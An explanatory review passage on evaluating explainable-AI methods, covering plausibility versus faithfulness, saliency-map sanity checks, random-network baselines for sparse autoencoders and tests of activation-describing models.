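Agreement with the radiologist can still be evidence that an explainer is faithful, if a faithful explainer would be more likely to agree than an unfaithful one.

Let $\pi$ be the probability that the model uses the expected feature, in this case the growth plates. Let $q$ be the probability that an unfaithful explainer highlights the growth plates anyway. Assume that a faithful explainer highlights them exactly when the model uses them, so that it agrees with the radiologist with probability $\pi$. Assume also that $\pi$ and $q$ do not depend on each other. That means the model is just as likely to use the growth plates whichever explainer we have, and an unfaithful explainer is just as likely to highlight them whatever the model uses. Bayes' rule then gives

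$$\frac{P(\text{faithful}\mid\text{agreement})}{P(\text{unfaithful}\mid\text{agreement})}=\frac{P(\text{faithful})}{P(\text{unfaithful})}\times\frac{\pi}{q}$$

The fraction $\pi/q$ is the *likelihood ratio*. Agreement makes faithfulness more probable if the ratio is above 1, less probable if it is below 1, and no more or less probable if $\pi=q$. After a mismatch, the ratio is $(1-\pi)/(1-q)$ instead.

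Under the same assumptions, with even prior odds that the explainer is faithful, the probability that the model uses the growth plates is $\pi(1+q)/(\pi+q)$ after agreement and $\pi(1-q)/(2-\pi-q)$ after a mismatch. The values of $\pi$ and $q$ in the table are made up for illustration.

| $\pi$ | $q$ | Explainer faithful, after agreement | Explainer faithful, after mismatch | Model uses growth plates, after agreement | Model uses growth plates, after mismatch |
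|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% | 50% | 95% | 45% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 75% | 12.5% | 97.5% | 79% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 25% | 87.5% | 47.5% | 4% |

When both values are 0.9, the radiologist learns nothing about the explainer from a map that matches her outlines. She learns little about the model either, because she already thought it 90% likely to use the growth plates.

When $\pi$ is 0.9 and $q$ is 0.3, agreement is useful evidence that the explanation is faithful. A mismatch would suggest that the explainer is wrong, since the model probably uses the growth plates.

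When $\pi$ is 0.3 and $q$ is 0.9, the score is misleading as a test of the explainer. The model probably uses something else, and an unfaithful explainer would highlight the bones regardless, so a matching map is a reason to doubt the explainer. Even after a match, the radiologist should think it slightly more likely than not that the model doesn't use the growth plates. A mismatch is evidence that the explainer is faithful and that the model doesn't use the growth plates. So we can answer the blame problem if we know roughly what $\pi$ and $q$ are, and the answer depends on their values.

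A model's accuracy does not establish that $\pi$ is high. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a model based on BERT, an early language network, to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage. It reached 65.7% accuracy. When they replaced every question with blank text, the model still gave its original answer in 64.0% of all cases and in 68.4% of those it had originally answered correctly. In most of the unchanged cases, its confidence fell by less than 0.1. The model often did not need the question, though it may still have used it when it was available. A person marking the evidence would almost certainly include the question, but an explainer that left it out might be describing this model correctly. BERT is old, and these percentages do not carry over to current systems, so evaluators need to measure $\pi$ for the model at hand.

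Ju and colleagues also give a reason to think that $q$ is low. Many explainers work from gradients or from deleting parts of the input, and don't use human annotations. They argue that if such an explainer picks out the words that people marked, it may well have got them from the model. This is a fair reason not to dismiss agreement altogether. But an edge detector doesn't use annotations either, and it would highlight the bones in a radiograph because bones have edges. So $q$ depends on how easily an explainer could find the expected feature from the input alone.

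For written explanations, $q$ could be very high, because language models have learned from human writing the reasons that people usually give for decisions. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites work in which people sometimes judged models' free-form explanations better than those written by crowdworkers. It argues that a model that gives a plausible rationale should be credited with writing rationales, but not with explaining its decision. People can also give plausible reasons that don't explain their decisions. In experiments the paper cites, participants gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the researchers had secretly switched. A chatbot that mentions open growth plates may just be repeating what textbooks say about bone age.

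Scoring more images does not necessarily strengthen the evidence. With $\pi=0.9$ and $q=0.3$, one match multiplies the odds of faithfulness by 3, and two independent matches would multiply them by 9. But if the explainer always highlights the middle of the image, and the bones are always there, the first match guarantees the second, and a thousand matches could be little stronger evidence than one. More matches would add evidence only if the images varied in ways that would expose this pattern, for example by having the bones off-centre.

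The assumption of independence can also fail. A saliency map can show that a model relies on a bone, but it can hardly show reliance on the overall brightness of the image. Such an explainer may therefore be faithful mostly when the model uses something with a clear location, such as a growth plate. In that case $\pi$ differs between faithful and unfaithful explainers, and the simple ratio no longer applies.

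### Whether plausibility and faithfulness are independent

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* goes further and argues that plausibility cannot indicate faithfulness at all. The argument uses a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The model and the explainer together produce the explanation. Comparing the explanation with a human one gives the plausibility score, and comparing it with the model gives the faithfulness score. Every path between the two scores therefore passes through the explanation. By the rules for such diagrams, the scores are *conditionally independent* given the explanation, which means that once we know the explanation, we can learn nothing more about one score from the other.

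This is correct, but it is far from enough to support the paper's conclusion. A fixed explanation and a fixed reference give only one plausibility score, and with no variation in the score, there is nothing to correlate with faithfulness. People use agreement scores to compare different explanations, and across those, plausibility and faithfulness may well be correlated.

A thermometer works the same way. If a doctor already knows that the reading is 39.2 °C, telling her that it is above 38 °C adds nothing, but readings above 38 °C are still good evidence of fever. The made-up case with $\pi=0.9$ and $q=0.3$ fits the paper's diagram, yet the explainer in it has a 75% chance of being faithful after agreement and only 12.5% after a mismatch.

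The paper also assumes that the explainers are already reasonably faithful. If they are all about equally faithful, any score has little variation in faithfulness to measure. The assumption suits the paper's other arguments, but it removes the differences that someone choosing an explainer would want to detect.

A better argument in the same paper is that people judge explainers by the wrong standard. It compares an explainer to a telescope, which makes hidden objects visible but doesn't create them. We should judge an explainer by whether it gets the model right, rather than by whether it gets the world right, which is the standard for the model. A radiologist's outlines show where the evidence is in a child's hand, so they help us judge the explainer only if the model uses the same evidence, which again depends on $\pi$.

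### The case for plausibility

The philosopher Paul Thagard made coherence with prior belief central to his account of how people judge explanations, and studies of human judgement have supported it. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* describes human evaluation as based on the same idea, that users more readily accept a method whose explanations match what they know. Acceptance matters in practice because the accuracy of a system's explanations makes no difference to a doctor's patients if she rejects them all.

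But people also find poor explanations coherent. In experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, participants tended to prefer explaining a patient's symptoms with one illness rather than several, even when the disease rates they had seen made several more likely. Comparing explanations with one's beliefs does catch gross failures. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) showed people explanations from two models and asked which model would perform better. They chose well when one model was much worse than the other, but found it far harder when both roughly fitted their beliefs. An engineer comparing two fairly good models faces this harder choice.

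Jacovi and Goldberg object that plausibility serves the person giving an explanation, who may want to persuade, rather than the person receiving it, who wants to understand how the model reached its decision. Once she understands that, she can judge for herself whether the steps were reasonable. They do expect users to apply prior knowledge, trusting a model less if its highlights fall on punctuation rather than meaningful words. But the user is then judging the model, and her judgement is only as reliable as the explanation is faithful.

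A more practical argument is that experts need reasons they can check. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, interviewed six nursing staff in German home care and six AI experts. The nursing staff wanted explanations tied to the patient and the task, and none asked how the algorithm worked. Six people are a small sample, but *AI4X Roadmap* (2025), which covers AI in the sciences, similarly argues that a technically sound explanation may mean nothing to experts if it does not connect with the concepts of their field. *An Ontology-Enabled Approach For User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (2024) proposes showing clinicians relevant medical literature next to a prediction and its explanation. This can help them decide whether to act on the prediction, and may give them grounds to reject a wrong one.

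This shows that experts need familiar concepts, but not necessarily familiar reasons. "The model relied on the hospital tag" is clear to a radiologist, and she can check it by looking for a tag. The explanation would still get a lower agreement score, because a tag is not evidence of age. Meske and colleagues accept the underlying distinction. They list plausibility separately from fidelity, factual truth, validity in the field and usefulness for the decision, and say that plausibility cannot replace the first three of these. In their view, an explanation may leave out detail to help the user, but may never give reasons that its basis does not support.

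Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, defend plausibility in a different way. They argue that a useful explanation must be both faithful and intelligible, and that it cannot be intelligible unless it is plausible. In their example from education, it would be nonsensical to explain that a model considers a student disengaged because the student did well on a problem. On this view, plausibility does not compete with faithfulness, because a useful explanation needs both.

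*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* gives a counterexample in which an explanation is intelligible but implausible. A model that distinguishes bees from flies labels a picture "bee" because of features of a flower in the picture. A heat map over the flower would puzzle most people, because they could not tell what the model had detected or why that should suggest a bee. If the explanation also named the flower features in text, they could follow how the model reached its answer, even though they know that a flower is the wrong reason to call something a bee.

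Pinto and Paquette nearly make the same point when they say that a faithful but implausible explanation is evidence of a problem with the model, such as overfitting to noise. People can use an explanation that way only if they understand it.

The bee paper does concede that plausible features are *sufficient* for understanding, because people can connect them to the prediction using what they already know. Even this seems too generous, since the paper also admits that some ambiguity remains when a heat map marks the right region. That fits Rudin's objection that such maps do not show how a model uses the regions they mark.

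Another argument for human-centred criteria is that the alternatives are weak. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) reports experiments with 1,150 people, which tested whether explanations helped them predict a classifier's decisions. None of the faithfulness metrics examined in the study appeared to predict when an explainer would be useful to participants, which is a serious problem for anyone who chooses explainers by those metrics alone. But the experiments did not measure how closely explanations matched annotations, so they support testing explanations with users and give no particular support to agreement scores.

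A plausible explanation is not automatically a sign that the prediction is right, though some people also take it as one. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* cites its authors' earlier work on two medical imaging tasks, where plausibility scores did not differ statistically significantly between correct and incorrect predictions. This result covers only the explainers and models in that work.

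Agreement is most useful when we know that the model uses the expected feature. Then $\pi=1$ and the likelihood ratio is $1/q$. If $q$ is 0.3, agreement raises a 50% probability of faithfulness to 77%. A mismatch then shows that the explainer is unfaithful, because a faithful one would have highlighted the feature. The expected feature can be a bad reason for the prediction. If an engineer has planted a hospital tag and confirmed that the model relies on it, a faithful map should mark the tag.

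It is hard to know that $\pi=1$. Akhavan Rahnama warns that building a dataset in which a certain feature determines the label is not enough, since the model may have learned something else. This is easier to establish with simple models. In a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and turns the total into a probability, each feature's exact contribution to that total is its weight times its value. A researcher can compare an explainer's numbers with these contributions and attribute any error to the explainer. However, an explainer that succeeds on simple models may still fail on the deep networks for which people need explainers.

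### When the mismatch is a discovery

So far we have mostly assumed that the radiologist's reference is correct. But if it is incomplete, a mismatch between it and the explanation may be the explainer's most valuable finding. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives examples of patterns that AI systems might find and experts might not know, such as new strategies in Go or unknown associations between genes and diseases. It argues that in science, learning which features a system uses is often more important than the prediction itself.

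*Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science* (2024) turns this into a procedure. Scientists take a model that outperforms human experts and identify which parts of the data are important to the model. Experts or generative AI models then interpret the results, which may match existing knowledge or lead to something new. An agreement score would be lowest for the new findings. Agreement is also weakest as a test of explainers in this setting, because a model that outperforms experts may do so by using evidence they don't use, in which case $\pi$ is low.

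Most surprising maps will not reveal a discovery. If the map for the bone-age model marks soft tissue near the wrist, the model may be using a sign of age that radiologists have missed. It may instead be using a shortcut, such as the way one hospital positions young children's hands, or the explainer may be wrong. To test the explainer, an engineer can alter the soft tissue in the images and see whether the model's output changes. If it does, she can test whether the sign is real by checking whether the soft tissue also tracks age in children from other hospitals.

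*AI4X Roadmap* recommends causal methods of this kind and warns that without them explanations may be plausible but scientifically misleading. The radiologist's opinion is useful for deciding which maps to investigate first, but it cannot replace either test. A map that confirms what she already believed needs the same checks as one that surprises her.

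## High scores for explanations that ignore the model, and low scores for accurate ones

An engineer can check whether a saliency map that highlights growth plates depends on what the model learned by running the same explainer on an untrained network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* with a network that estimates bone age. They used *guided backpropagation*, which computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the layers. They made one map of a child's hand with the trained network and another after replacing all its weights with random numbers, and the two were virtually indistinguishable. Both maps would get about the same score for agreement with a radiologist's outlines, so a high score could not show that the trained network used the bones.

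### Randomising the weights and the labels

The radiograph was one illustration from a larger experiment. What a network has learned is in its weights, so an explainer whose maps stay the same when the weights change cannot be explaining what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues tested this on a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They randomised the layer nearest the output, then the next layer as well, and so on down to the input, making a new map after each step. This took 17 steps for the ImageNet network. They also randomised one layer at a time with the rest intact, to see which layers each map depended on.

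In their other test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it was more than 95% accurate on the shuffled data, which it could manage only by memorising. On new images it did no better than guessing. If an explainer produces the same map for this network and for one trained on the correct labels, the map cannot show how the images relate to their labels.

They compared maps with four measures. Two were Spearman's rank correlation, with and without the signs of the attributions. The third, the *structural similarity index* (SSIM), compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches. The fourth compares *histograms of gradients* (HOG), which summarise the directions of the edges in each part of a map. All four measures stayed within 0.005 of zero when real maps were compared with random noise, so a high value means that two maps have something in common.

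| Explainer | After randomising the weights | After training on random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks up |
| Integrated gradients, and gradient times input | Outline stays, signs change | Digit stays visible, signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Some change, but most of the digit stays marked |

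Grad-CAM makes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer, weighting each part of that layer by its effect on the output. Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM and the plain gradient as passing, and guided backpropagation as failing. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps together, also fails.

Whether integrated gradients and gradient times input pass the randomisation test depends on the similarity measure. The shape of a bird was still visible in their maps after several steps of randomisation, and SSIM, HOG and the unsigned rank correlation all reflected this. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. The same pixels kept large values, but their signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against "bird", had become random. Someone looking at a heat map without signs would miss this change. Grad-CAM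 passed on other measures, but its SSIM on the ImageNet network stayed near the top, alongside the two methods that failed.

### Why an edge detector looks like an explanation

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the saliency maps with the output of an *edge detector*, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model or training data. Its output looked strikingly similar to some of the maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. In a typical photograph, many of the edges are on the object, so a viewer who expects the classifier to rely on the bird will see a bird in the edges and take it as confirmation.

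Some explainers multiply the gradient by the input, which is one way edges and outlines can get into a map. The background pixels in an image of a handwritten digit are zero, so the product is zero there too, and it shows the digit even if the gradient is random.

The other way comes from convolution, in which a network slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, over the image. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3-by-3 filter $w$, which adds up the filter's positive outputs and ignores the negative ones. For a pixel away from the border, the gradient is

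$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

where $l$ is the network's output, and $a$ is 1 at positions where the filter's output is positive and 0 elsewhere. In a flat area all the nearby values of $a$ are equal, so every pixel has the same gradient. The gradient can change only where some of the filter's outputs switch on or off, which happens at edges.

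A single row of pixels shows how an untrained filter can produce a map that marks an edge. Suppose the brightness values are 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5, and an arbitrary filter adds −2 times the left neighbour, 0.5 times the pixel itself and 1 times the right neighbour. In the flat stretches the output is negative, so the network sets it to zero. The output is positive only at the fourth pixel (3.5) and the fifth (5.5). The gradients for the eight pixels are then 0, 0, −2, −1.5, 1.5, 1, 0 and 0, so the only nonzero values are around the boundary. Adebayo and colleagues think that deeper networks may behave similarly, but they do not prove it. On a radiograph, an open growth plate is a dark gap between bright pieces of bone, so it has an edge on each side.

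### Whether the task is to blame

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected that a good explainer could fail the weight test because of the task. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A random network can still form a usable representation of the image, and a map of what affects its output might reasonably mark the digit. The right map for the trained network also marks the digit, so a resemblance between the two maps is not evidence against the explainer.

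They drew this as a causal diagram. The task determines what the trained model has learned, and it also determines which images the researchers use for the maps. It is therefore a *confounder*, a common cause that can distort the apparent effect of the model on the map. Their remedy is to average the difference over several tasks:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\,P(t\mid x)$$

Here $S$ is the saliency map, $M_t$ is a model trained on task $t$, $M'$ is a random network, and $P(t\mid x)$ is the probability of the task given the image. The original test uses only natural tasks, such as naming the digit.

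Yona and Greenfeld then built tasks in which the trained and random networks should have different maps. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digit images, and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. Both reached 99% accuracy. They also put pairs of photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, with only one determining the label. On these tasks, the guided backpropagation maps for the trained networks differed visibly from those for random ones. In the two-object images, the trained networks' maps marked the object that determined the label. Plain gradients did equally well.

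These results show that guided backpropagation responds to the model on some tasks, so Adebayo and colleagues went too far in calling such methods independent of the model. However, the evidence consists of example maps without similarity scores, and the 2018 study had warned against judging maps by eye. The objection also helps little with the bone-age network. If the trained and random networks produce the same map of a hand, the engineer cannot use the map to find out whether the trained one has learned anything, even if the task causes the match. Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should debug a model with an explainer that ignores it. They worry that the test, done carefully, is too weak to separate the many explainers that pass.

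### How later work revised the checks

An explainer can also pass for a bad reason. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that random noise does extremely well. SSIM includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a constant. Independent noise has an expected covariance of zero, which makes the factor small, and the check counts a small value as a large change. An explainer that ignored the model and printed new noise each time would pass. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise to some extent, which may be part of the reason they did so well in 2018.

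Binder and colleagues also explain how a faithful explainer could do badly on the randomisation test. Randomisation that starts at the output leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the layers above them cannot either, so a faithful map should leave the grass unmarked both before and after. When they randomised everything above layer 12 in an ImageNet network, lake surfaces, skin and grass all stayed irrelevant. They also randomised a late layer of ResNet, which has connections that skip past layers. The new outputs still correlated with the old ones, so the maps should have stayed similar too. Guided backpropagation, which fails the test, did better than the plain gradient when they covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output.

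Randomising every layer largely deals with the problem of the lower layers, but not with noise or the choice of measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers and found that one explainer's maps were almost identical to the originals when measured by HOG (0.99) or rank correlation (1.00), but clearly different when measured by SSIM (about 0.45 to 0.56). *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a map that kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original after full randomisation, even though its ranking of image patches had partly reversed and its top tenth of patches overlapped with the original top tenth about as much as expected by chance. The paper concludes that cosine similarity alone is unreliable for smooth maps without negative values.

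A low similarity can also have several causes. In *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), some maps become blank after full randomisation and get a similarity of 0 by convention, while two others become negatively correlated with the originals. Researchers therefore need to check how a map changed before counting a low similarity as a pass.

Researchers still use the checks, but usually claim less for them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls them necessary but not sufficient, and Nauta and colleagues recommend several random runs in case two maps are similar by chance. Developers can also design a method to pass the checks. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified gradient times input so that the misleading outline of a digit disappeared from the map of a network trained on random labels, but the remaining marks could still be wrong. Adebayo has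 since co-written *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which argues for building interpretability into training instead of explaining opaque models afterwards.

### An exact explanation that scores zero

Low agreement scores can mislead too. The explanations for Wang and Wang's linear digit classifier were exact, yet their pointing-game score fell from 100% to 0% after a change to the corner pixel that left every prediction the same. Training had given that pixel a weight of zero for every digit. Wang and Wang changed the ten weights so that the pixel added the same amount $\delta$ to the score $s_i$ of each digit $i$. If "7" was ahead of "1" by 4.1 to 3.2 and $\delta$ is 10, "7" is now ahead by 14.1 to 13.2. Converting the scores to probabilities makes no difference either, because the extra term cancels:

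$$\frac{e^{s_i+\delta}}{\sum_k e^{s_k+\delta}}=\frac{e^{\delta}e^{s_i}}{e^{\delta}\sum_k e^{s_k}}=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The corner pixel must have had a non-zero value for this to work, since a weight times zero is zero. Wang and Wang describe the background of the original images as zero, so the classifier presumably received rescaled images. Standardising brightness, a common step, turns every background pixel into the same negative number. If the background had stayed at zero, the original 100% would have been automatic, because only pixels on the digit could have contributed. Even random weights would have scored a hit whenever at least one of those pixels counted in the digit's favour.

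Much of the fall comes from using the pointing game as the metric. Suppose the pixels on the digit contribute 20 in total, the largest of them contributes 1, and the altered corner contributes 1.1. The pointing game now records a miss, but the share of attribution inside the box falls only from 100% to 95%. The explanation was exact, so it would be wrong to treat the 0% as a measure of the explainer's quality.

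### Untrained networks that give the right answers

In their other experiment, Wang and Wang left the networks untrained and altered the images instead. For each ImageNet picture, they calculated how changing each pixel would affect the network's error on the correct label. They then moved every pixel slightly in the direction that reduced the error, and repeated this for 30 steps. Attackers reverse this procedure to make a network misclassify an image. With about a thousand classes, guessing is 0.1% accurate.

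| Network | Untrained, original images | Untrained, altered images | Trained, original images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.09% | 64.66% | 52.56% |
| VGG-16 | 0.10% | 99.96% | 72.23% |
| MnasNet | 0.11% | 64.59% | 71.72% |

Wang and Wang describe the alterations as imperceptible to people. They limited the change in each pixel value to 0.3, which would be plainly visible on a scale from 0 to 1. But such networks usually receive standardised values, and 0.3 is less than a tenth of their full range.

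The Grad-CAM maps covered the objects neatly for the trained VGG-16 but not for the untrained one, although both classified the altered images correctly. With several other explainers, the untrained network's maps for the altered images looked more like its maps for the original images, which it misclassified, than like the trained network's maps. An agreement score would penalise the explainers for this, even though the untrained network had never learned to recognise the objects.

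So a network can be right on 99.96% of a set of images without using the evidence that people would use. Wang and Wang used the correct label to alter each image, which put the answer into the pixels, so the experiment does not show that untrained networks can recognise objects. It also does not prove that the odd-looking maps were faithful, because an explainer that produced noise would miss the objects too. The comparison changes both the network and the images, and Wang and Wang do not report the accuracy of trained networks on altered images, which would help to separate the two effects.

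### Readable features from random transformers

Researchers have since run similar controls on language models. A language model turns text into *activations*, long lists of numbers that it passes from layer to layer. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rebuilds each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary. Researchers call these entries features or *latents* and hope that each corresponds to a concept the model uses. To score a latent, one language model reads the passages that activate it and writes a short description, such as "sentiment terms". A model then uses the description to predict where the latent will be active. Latents that people can easily put into words therefore tend to score well.

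Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. In many settings, the automated interpretability scores were similar for the trained and random models, especially the larger ones. When they ran the trained model on inputs in which each word was fresh random noise, the scores fell close to chance, so the scoring method does not give everything a high score. But a high average score does not prove that the latents reflect something the model learned, because latents from random models often get similar scores.

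This result does not show that latents from trained models are meaningless. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spread across tokens, the words and word fragments that the model reads. In random models, latents tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as would be expected if the latents became more abstract. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a sparse structure and that random networks preserve or even sharpen it. If so, a latent for a single word may faithfully describe a random network, which does little more than pass words along.

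Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the explainer. One version fixed the dictionary at random directions, and another fixed the part that determines when each latent is active. A "soft-frozen" version let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or more. These baselines came close to fully trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting concepts from single latents (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). The editing test checks, for example, whether changing latents can move Paris to Japan in the model's answers while keeping French as the language spoken there.

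Several of the closest matches come from the soft-frozen version, which is far from random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component 0.6 times its length. With fully fixed directions, the editing score was only 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the trained version. Concept detection is a stronger case, because the fixed directions matched the trained ones at 0.70 in one setting. With tens of thousands of latents, some will line up with a concept by chance.

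Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. Accurate reconstruction is therefore not enough to show that an autoencoder has found the right features. They present their results as a criticism of current evaluation rather than a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

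### Descriptions of a model's activations

Other explainers use a second language model, the describer, which receives activations from the target model and answers questions about them in words. *Activation Oracles* (2025), for example, trains a describer whose prompt contains activations at placeholder positions, followed by an ordinary question. The describer may give a sensible answer based on what it learned in its own training rather than on information in the target model.

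*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests two methods for describing a model's activations in words, using models with 8 billion parameters. The first benchmark covers simple facts, such as the currency of the United States. With Llama 3.1, LIT, which trains a model to write the descriptions, averaged 0.64, and Patchscopes, which needs no training, averaged 0.38. Llama 3.1 also averaged 0.64 when it saw only the original text. A good score on this benchmark is therefore no evidence that a method used anything in the activations beyond the text.

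The describer might instead be recovering the text from the activations. To test whether this would be enough, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the text, then gave only the reconstruction to an ordinary language model. The language model scored 0.82 on currencies, where LIT scored 0.79, and 0.76 on athletes' sports, where LIT scored 0.84. So text recovery could explain most, though possibly not all, of LIT's success on the benchmark.

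They then taught the target model facts about fictional people. In the first set, details such as country and favourite food fitted the stereotypes that go with each name. In the second they shuffled the details, and in the third they invented both the people and the details. These are the scores for naming a person's country:

| Facts taught to the target model | LIT | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Details that fit the name | 0.72 | 0.36 |
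| Shuffled details | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Invented people and details | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Li and colleagues confirmed that the target model had learned the invented facts, so a lack of knowledge in the target model cannot explain the score of zero. With shuffled facts, the describer's answers matched the original stereotypes better than they matched what the target model had learned. The high score in the first row therefore reflects, at least largely, what the describer could guess from a name.

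In the reverse test, the describer learned the invented facts and the target did not. A describer that reported only what the target had learned should have failed, but LIT scored 0.45 on favourite foods. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so guessing would score about 0.10 or more. LIT's 0.12 on countries could be luck, but its 0.45 on foods is hard to explain that way, so there the describer was supplying facts that the target did not have.

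A newer method, the *natural language autoencoder*, includes its own test. One model describes an activation in words, and another rebuilds the activation from the description. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that a good reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation. The description could still be wrong, just as an inaccurate nickname can identify the right person. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares each reconstruction with activations from other cases to estimate how similar they would be by chance. This accounts for similarity that any two activations would share, but it does not answer the objection.

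Experiments support this objection. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a scoring method based on the descriptions ranked the true account of an activation above accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It also picked the right activation from 40 candidates 95% of the time, against 2.5% by chance. Generic descriptions that would suit any activation could not produce these results. But the method could barely distinguish the true account from a copy with a single claim made false. A reader could therefore identify the right activation and still be unable to trust a particular sentence about it.

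Two papers also give evidence that some descriptions do draw on the activations. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions in the text. The describer could not have copied the word from the text, though it might have guessed it from the hints. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) combined the activations of three words to form an analogy whose answer was a fourth word. In control tests, neither the describer's first mentioning one of the three words nor the third word's activation alone accounted for the results, which rules out simple word association as the main explanation.

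More training does not reliably make the descriptions more truthful. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that a different training signal curbed the growth of invented claims while keeping the descriptions useful. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether descriptions could reveal that a hint had misled a model or that the model had silently made something up. Performance improved on all the tests early in training, but could get worse on some with longer training.

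## Choosing or training for agreement

An engineer can raise the bone-age model's agreement score in three ways. She can try different explainers, or tune the one she has, until the maps match the radiologist's outlines. She can keep the explainer fixed and retrain the model until the maps match. Or she can train both together. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* separates these cases because a higher score means something different in each.

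| What changes | What may improve | What may happen instead |
|---|---|---|
| The explainer | The maps describe the model more accurately | The maps show what people expect, whatever the model does |
| The model | The model relies more on the expected evidence | The maps change but the model relies on the same things as before |
| Both | Either of these, or both | Either failure, with less chance of telling which |

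### Changing the explainer while the model stays fixed

Suppose the bone-age model relies on the bones for 60% of images and on the hospital tag for the rest. A completely faithful explainer would mark the bones on exactly 60% of them. If the current explainer is poor and marks the bones on only 30%, a better one could raise agreement and faithfulness together. Above 60%, some of the matches must come from images where the model used the tag. If the model uses the expected feature on a share $\pi$ of images and the explainer marks it on a share $m$, then

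$$\text{share of faithful maps}\le 1-|m-\pi|$$

An explainer tuned until it marks the bones every time is therefore wrong about this model on 40% of images. Someone who chooses an explainer by its agreement score usually does not know $\pi$, so she cannot tell when more agreement starts to reduce faithfulness.

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* analyses the effect of choosing explainers for their plausibility. The researchers trained five networks, identical except for their random starting weights, to sort brain tumours on MRI scans into high and low grade. They ran each network on 74 test scans, for 370 cases in total, and made heat maps with 16 explainers. They measured plausibility as the share of a map's salient features that fell inside the tumour mask. They called a map *misleading* if its plausibility was high, the network gave the correct grade a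 low probability, and the gap between the two values exceeded a threshold. Explainers with higher average plausibility tended to produce a larger share of misleading maps, and the rank correlation across the 16 was high.

Some of that correlation is built in, because a map must be highly plausible to count as misleading. Suppose a network is wrong on 10 scans in 100. One explainer draws plausible maps for 30% of scans and another for 60%, in both cases regardless of whether the network is right. The first will produce about 3 misleading maps and the second about 6. But with either explainer, about one plausible map in ten accompanies a wrong answer, so a plausible map from the second is no more likely to be misleading than one from the first.

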